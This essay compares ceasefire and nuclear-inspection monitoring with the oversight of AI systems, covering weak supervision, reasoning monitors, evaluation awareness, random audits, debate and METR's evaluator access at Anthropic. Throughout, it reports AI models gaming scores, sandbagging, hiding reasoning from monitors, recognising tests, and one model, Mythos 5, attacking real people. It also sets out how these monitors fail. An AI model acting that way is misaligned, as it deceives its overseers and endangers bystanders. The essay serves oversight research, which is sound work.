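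Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes a test in which AI systems tried to improve on this. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results. They closed almost all of the remaining gap for about $18,000, according to a summary of the technical paper, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

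The agents could compare their ideas because the test scored each one against correct answers. An overseer who was actually weaker than the model would have no such score. Anthropic reports that the agents also found ways to raise the score that the researchers had not anticipated and that did not solve the problem. It concludes that designing good tests is becoming a bigger bottleneck than coming up with ideas.

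*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that models trained with much weaker reasoners gained close to 94% of the improvement that expensive reinforcement learning would have given them. This is a different measure from the performance gap recovered, so it does not mean that the method beat Anthropic's human researchers.

A student might also sandbag, which means deliberately producing work that looks acceptable but is worse than it can do. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested models that researchers had trained to sandbag in mathematics, science and programming. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking. Reinforcement learning worked reliably if the models first trained on examples of a weaker model's work, which broke the pattern of underperforming. Sandbagging that a model learned by itself might be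 harder to remove than sandbagging that researchers had trained into it.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, mainly because this improves their results. In reasoning monitoring, an overseer reads this text, usually together with the model's actions, and flags anything suspicious for a person or an automatic safeguard to handle. The overseer can be weaker than the model because recognising a stated plan to cheat is easier than detecting the cheating in a finished program. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies, called the opportunity to monitor reasoning "new and fragile".

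The method has already helped to expose real misconduct. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents, such as AI systems hacking other companies, left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. Any incidents that left no evidence would be missing from the known cases.

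A model's written reasoning is useful only if a reader can follow it and it includes the steps that matter. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call these two properties legibility and coverage. They had a language model score both, and checked the scores by deliberately damaging some of the reasoning. The reasoning of several leading models scored well on difficult benchmarks. The test measured how models write by default, and Emmons and colleagues warn that it cannot replace tests with models that try to evade the monitor.

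Coverage is likely to be better when a model needs to write down its working to solve the problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites supporting results from a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which monitors did worse when researchers inserted a hint that mainly changed the final answer than when they added a condition that shaped the intermediate steps. A model can copy a leaked answer without mentioning it, but it can hardly carry out a long calculation under a new condition without the condition showing up in its written work.

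Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without any written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives these figures and says that newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. This was still difficult for them over tens of thousands of words, and the tests do not show how often models do it without instructions.

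AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. The good scores of 2025 are consistent with this because they came from older models under easier conditions, but an overseer cannot rely on last year's measurement. A model that can do 40 minutes' work unseen could also plan something simple unseen, though the mathematics test does not show that any model has done so.

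### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. AISI reported that, in a test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

Suppose an unsafe model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves otherwise. If it suspects 96% of tests, a single pass lowers a reader's belief that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 49%. A hundred passes would lower it to under 2% if each test had an independent 4% chance of fooling the model. Those passes would be much weaker evidence if the only tests that fooled the model were dull tasks in which it had nothing to gain by misbehaving.

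The 96% figure does not show that the model behaves like this, because the model may consider that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. How often the model suspects a test in ordinary use also matters. If it does so just as often, it would have the same reason to behave well there.

Other evidence also suggests that awareness of being tested changes results. OpenAI writes that it has already influenced tests of how models behave, and that o3 and later models reasoned about their situation more as training progressed, even though the training was aimed at capabilities. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the company Goodfire which found that newer open models mention being tested more often and that this makes them look safer than they are. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports similar behaviour in several Chinese models, including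 Kimi K2.6, which scored 60% on a measure of evaluation awareness by the Singapore laboratory Neo Research. That score and AISI's 96% come from different tests, so they do not show which model is more aware.

A model does not always behave better when it suspects it is being tested. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

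An overseer who read only the reasoning might have taken this for an honest mistake about what was real. The direct questions make that explanation less convincing, though they don't establish why the model attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

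## Which monitoring designs carry over to the oversight of AI

A search found no published comparisons between ceasefire monitoring and AI oversight, so the comparison here is an argument rather than a finding. It has to cover two kinds of oversight: people or weaker models judging an AI system's work, and governments or independent evaluators checking on the company that built it. A company can deny outsiders access much as an army can, but a model has little control over who examines it.

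### Nuclear inspections and AI treaties

The nearest published analogy comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines what more than 50 years of nuclear verification imply for governments that might limit AI development and want to check on one another. Under the non-proliferation treaties, states declare all their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it and keep the declared sites under surveillance. The inspectors look for secret sites using tips from national intelligence agencies and their own more limited information.

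Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier system that concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments then strengthened the rules. Monitors had the same trouble with the ports in Korea and the arms lists in El Salvador. The good record of the later systems may overstate how well they worked, since it cannot include a secret programme that nobody found.

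For AI, Baker considers rules on training large models, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Mechanisms built into the chips would help show whether their owners were following the rules, and inspectors would check that nobody had removed or altered these mechanisms. States would worry about secrecy, but Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments could extend quickly, because all the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones.

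*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such checks might work. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that they stayed there. The operator would keep a register of what the chips had done, and a verifier would rerun some of the declared work to check the register. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow. Tracking would give inspectors a baseline that does not depend on the operator's word, which monitors in Ukraine never had. But rerunning the work requires a data centre that both sides trust, and most of the other methods need years of development.

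Arms control also offers some guidance on who should inspect. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (AMC, 2026) finds that international institutions have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. It suggests monitoring computing continuously and keeping on-site inspections as a backstop. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), from the same centre's research sprint, recommends that governments begin with agreements to oversee individual AI laboratories while they prepare an international body.

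The analogy has limits even between governments. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that some arms control agreements rest partly on both sides accepting parity, but an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint because the winner might gain a lasting monopoly. The limit is more basic for the oversight of models, because an inspector can count chips as a monitor counts howitzers, but the count does not show whether a model will cheat on a task.

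### Refusals and unreadable reasoning

A model can decline to answer a question about its work, or write reasoning that nobody can follow. An overseer can log both, as the SMM logged closed roads, and report each as a share of attempts.

A model's unreadable reasoning and refusals are much harder to interpret than a roadblock. A guard who closes a road has decided to do so or is obeying someone who has, but a model's reasoning may become unreadable without any decision. Training that rewards only correct answers does little to keep reasoning readable, and developers train models to refuse some requests. If a model's reasoning were unreadable in 20% of the tasks on which it cheats and 15% of the others, one unreadable passage would raise an estimated 50% chance of cheating only to 57%.

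An overseer can at least measure how often a model produces unreadable passages innocently, by running it on thousands of tasks where cheating would gain nothing. Those tasks must be about as hard as the ones under suspicion, or the comparison will mostly reflect differences in difficulty. The SMM could never measure the equivalent rate for the parties it monitored.

The SMM's rule of not counting unchecked weapons as withdrawn carries over better than its suspicions about closed roads. If an overseer reviews 1,000 pieces of work and can follow the reasoning in 850, it should report that it checked 850 and could not check 150. The developer can then hold back the 150 or have the model redo them. The overseer does not need to know why the reasoning was unreadable. But a developer might train the model until its reasoning always reads well, which would not make the reasoning true.

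### Reasoning that training can distort

Soldiers in Ukraine could jam the SMM's drones because the drones flew within their reach. Training can similarly interfere with a model's written reasoning. If a grader sees and scores the reasoning, a model that cheats without writing about it will score higher than one that cheats openly, so training will favour hidden cheating even if nobody intends it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of its own risks, lists exposing reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" among the issues.

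The Sinai sensors survived because both armies had reasons to leave them alone. A developer also has a reason not to tamper with a model's written reasoning, since its own staff rely on it to catch misconduct. The developer can prevent graders from seeing the reasoning during training, and an outside evaluator could check this in the training records.

But distorted reasoning is harder to notice than a lost drone signal, because it can look normal. It is more like the FMLN's list of weapons, which looked like a complete inventory. An overseer who does not know that the reasoning is unreliable will be reassured to find no plan stated in it.

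The best protection is a second source that fails for different reasons, such as a record of the commands an agent ran and the files it changed. Like a seismometer, this record shows what happened but not why, and it should be kept where the agent cannot alter it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, argues that companies should treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

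Someone still has to interpret the record. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model reviewed another's actions and tried to tell whether it was pursuing a second task besides the one it had been given. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A camera films an army equally clearly however clever the army is, but a weak model may miss what a stronger one is doing even with a complete log.

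Interference also has innocent or trivial causes in both settings. Samir Puri, a former SMM monitor, recalls in The Irish Times' *How might an end to fighting in Ukraine be enforced* (2025) that the separatists sometimes used the mission's drones for target practice. An overseer who finds damaged reasoning should look for other evidence before concluding that the model has a plan.

### Questions with known answers

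At Suez in 1970, the Americans could not prove that Egypt had moved its missiles because they had no picture from the moment the ceasefire began. Tests with known answers give an AI overseer the kind of reference point the Americans lacked, and let it measure its own mistakes. Suppose researchers plant 50 bugs in a program and the overseer finds 40 of them, or 80%. If it also finds eight bugs that nobody planted, the program probably had about ten such bugs, of which the overseer missed about two.

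This estimate assumes that the real bugs are as easy to find as the planted ones. If a stronger model hides bugs so well that the overseer finds only 20% of them, eight finds would mean about 40 bugs, including 32 the overseer missed. Researchers cannot easily plant bugs harder to find than any they know how to make.

A test also loses value when training teaches models to pass it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game tests of alignment. Ceasefire monitors can recognize a withdrawn howitzer, but Cotra observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra also worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" goes beyond what the science can support.

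Checking a model's identity is easier. A developer could let evaluators test a well-behaved model and release a different one, much as a party in Ukraine could swap one howitzer for another if monitors had no serial numbers. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a secure part of a chip, which would confirm that the model's code and weights (the numbers set by training) match those of the version people use. The principle is sound, though a determined state may be able to defeat existing chips. This method would show which model the evaluators had tested, but not how that model would behave with different instructions or tools.

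### Unannounced visits and tests a model can recognise

The OSCE team in Nagorno-Karabakh announced its visits, and the shooting usually stopped during them. An implausible company name or an overly convenient temptation can reveal a safety test without any announcement. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, so it had something close to advance notice. METR had raised a similar concern about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

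According to inspection theory, inspections should come as a surprise. The simplest way to surprise an AI agent is to let it do its ordinary tasks, then pick some at random for a thorough review. Because the tasks are real, the agent has no staged test to recognise, and it cannot know which tasks the overseer will pick. Suppose the agent cheats on 100 of 10,000 tasks. If the overseer reviews 5% of all the tasks and recognises half of the cheating in those it reviews, it has a 92% chance of catching the agent at least once.

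If the agent cheats only once, the chance that a random review catches it is 2.5%, and the review comes after the damage. Random reviews work much better against frequent, minor misconduct, such as faking test results, than against a single attack on the company's own systems. To learn about rare and dangerous acts, overseers have to stage opportunities for the agent to commit them, and these are probably the hardest scenarios to make convincing.

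Overseers might instead try to ensure that a model could never tell tests from real work. A party that cannot tell when it is being inspected has to comply all the time, and a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would likewise behave well all the time. But uncertainty can make a model behave worse. In AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people while often reasoning that they were simulated. Deterrence also needs a penalty that matters to the party under inspection, and nobody knows whether the prospect of retraining or shutdown influences a model the way the prospect of sanctions influences a government.

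### Joint teams and debate

The Global Observatory's *What Would It Take for a Ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine* (2025) describes joint commissions of the two sides as a typical part of ceasefire monitoring. These commissions work much like an AI debate. The judge of a debate looks only at the point on which the two models still disagree, just as the observers in the Nuba Mountains went to the place named in a complaint.

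The joint teams had two advantages that AI debaters may lack. Each army had its own sources of information, and each wanted to expose the other's violations, at least when it was not hiding the same kind itself. Two copies of one model have the same knowledge and the same blind spots. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they overlook the same errors.

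Training can supply some of the missing rivalry, as it did in Google DeepMind's experiment with a solver and a critic. But those models oppose each other because of how they are scored. Armies had lives and territory at stake, and even they sometimes kept each other's secrets, as in Angola. If two copies of a model ever did better by protecting each other than by winning the debate, a weak judge would see them agree and have little reason to doubt them.

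Copies of a model make better opponents than armies do in one respect, because a critic with the same training as the author is roughly as capable, whereas a rebel group without aircraft sees far fewer of the government's violations than the government itself does. A developer could keep the two evenly matched and reduce their shared blind spots by using a critic of similar ability from another company. It could also let the critic run the program or read logs that the author has not seen, which would give the critic its own information, as scouts do for an army. Models that have learned from much the same text may still overlook many of the same errors, though.

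### Powers that no ceasefire monitor had

A developer can put its own model back in exactly the same situation and run it again, which no monitor could do with an army. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, 300 runs have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. The developer can also change one detail, such as whether a victim appears to be real, and see whether the behaviour changes. Investigators used simulations in this way after Mythos 5's attacks. Nobody could replay a night in Donetsk without the SMM's cameras to see whether there would have been more shelling.

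Ceasefire monitors could examine a general's intentions only by asking, but researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes between the question and the answer. They sometimes find patterns that correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a suspicion that the situation is a test. This evidence does not depend on what the model writes, though the methods are imperfect and leave most of the computation unexplained.

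A developer that finds misconduct can retrain the model, withdraw it or restrict what it can do, without waiting for an international vote. Retraining can backfire by removing only the misconduct that the overseer detected. Keeping some tests out of training is safer, because the developer can then use them to check whether retraining also removed misconduct the overseer had missed.

Finally, the developer can inspect a model's weights without the model's consent, whereas the SMM needed permission from sentries and foreign ministries. This advantage is smaller when the model is an agent that can alter its own logs, and anyone outside the company lacks it.

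### Evidence the overseer may not understand

The main disadvantage for people overseeing AI is that access may not help them. Ceasefire monitors lacked force and often lacked access, but they usually understood what they saw. A person can read every line of a long program and still not notice the one that makes it unsafe.

To detect a violation or an error, a monitor must have access to it and recognise it. A patrol that can reach only 30% of hidden guns but recognises every gun it reaches detects a larger share than an AI overseer that can read everything but recognises only 10% of errors. If the estimated chance of an error is 50% before that overseer reads the work, it falls only to 47% when the overseer reports none. Reading the same work again adds little if the overseer lacks the same knowledge each time, just as repeated patrols found nothing in places they could not enter.

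Most remedies for weak monitors improve their access, for example by clearing roads, flying over minefields or allowing visits without notice. An AI overseer with full access instead needs help recognizing what it sees. Debate, staged oversight and smaller claims are attempts to provide that help. Among the ceasefire designs, the joint team comes closest to providing it, because an enemy officer on the team could explain what a new trench was for.

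AI systems also change faster than armies. A howitzer in 2021 looked much as it had in 2014, so monitors could keep using what they had learned. An AI overseer has to measure its own accuracy again for each new model.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Access is still the first problem for outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or might help malicious actors, so evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

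METR used its access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what they received: data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

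*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the access was limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised METR. Readers could not check most of the reasoning because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could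 help rival companies speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on similar grounds.

The redactions reveal little because the reason for them is plausible. Suppose a company with something to hide would redact this much 90% of the time, and a company with only trade secrets to protect would do so 80% of the time. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company had something to hide would raise that to only 53% after seeing the redactions. The SMM faced a similar difficulty when it withheld the locations of weapons stores because the other side could have attacked them. War on the Rocks, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes this as a general problem of arms control, in which the access that reassures one side can also expose the other's vulnerabilities.

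METR handled the redactions much as the SMM handled closed roads. It had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust.

The access also produced a finding that Anthropic had not published. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's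 early warning threshold. A company that sells AI may welcome a finding of rapid progress, so the less welcome finding that it may have missed its own warning threshold is better evidence that METR was not simply repeating its host's view.

METR's terms have varied between exercises. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted. For a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. An evaluator that can withhold approval has some protection under this arrangement, but readers cannot see what the company changed.

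An AI company, like the host of a ceasefire mission, can also decide whether to invite the evaluator back. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Observers in Sri Lanka and Eritrea also risked expulsion, but they did not usually have to consider job offers from the army they were monitoring. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

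If a second body could examine the full evidence in confidence, the public would not have to rely on METR's judgement alone, and Anthropic's competitors would still learn nothing. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena the evidence from Anthropic. Unlike the OSCE, Congress would not need the consent of the party it was inspecting.
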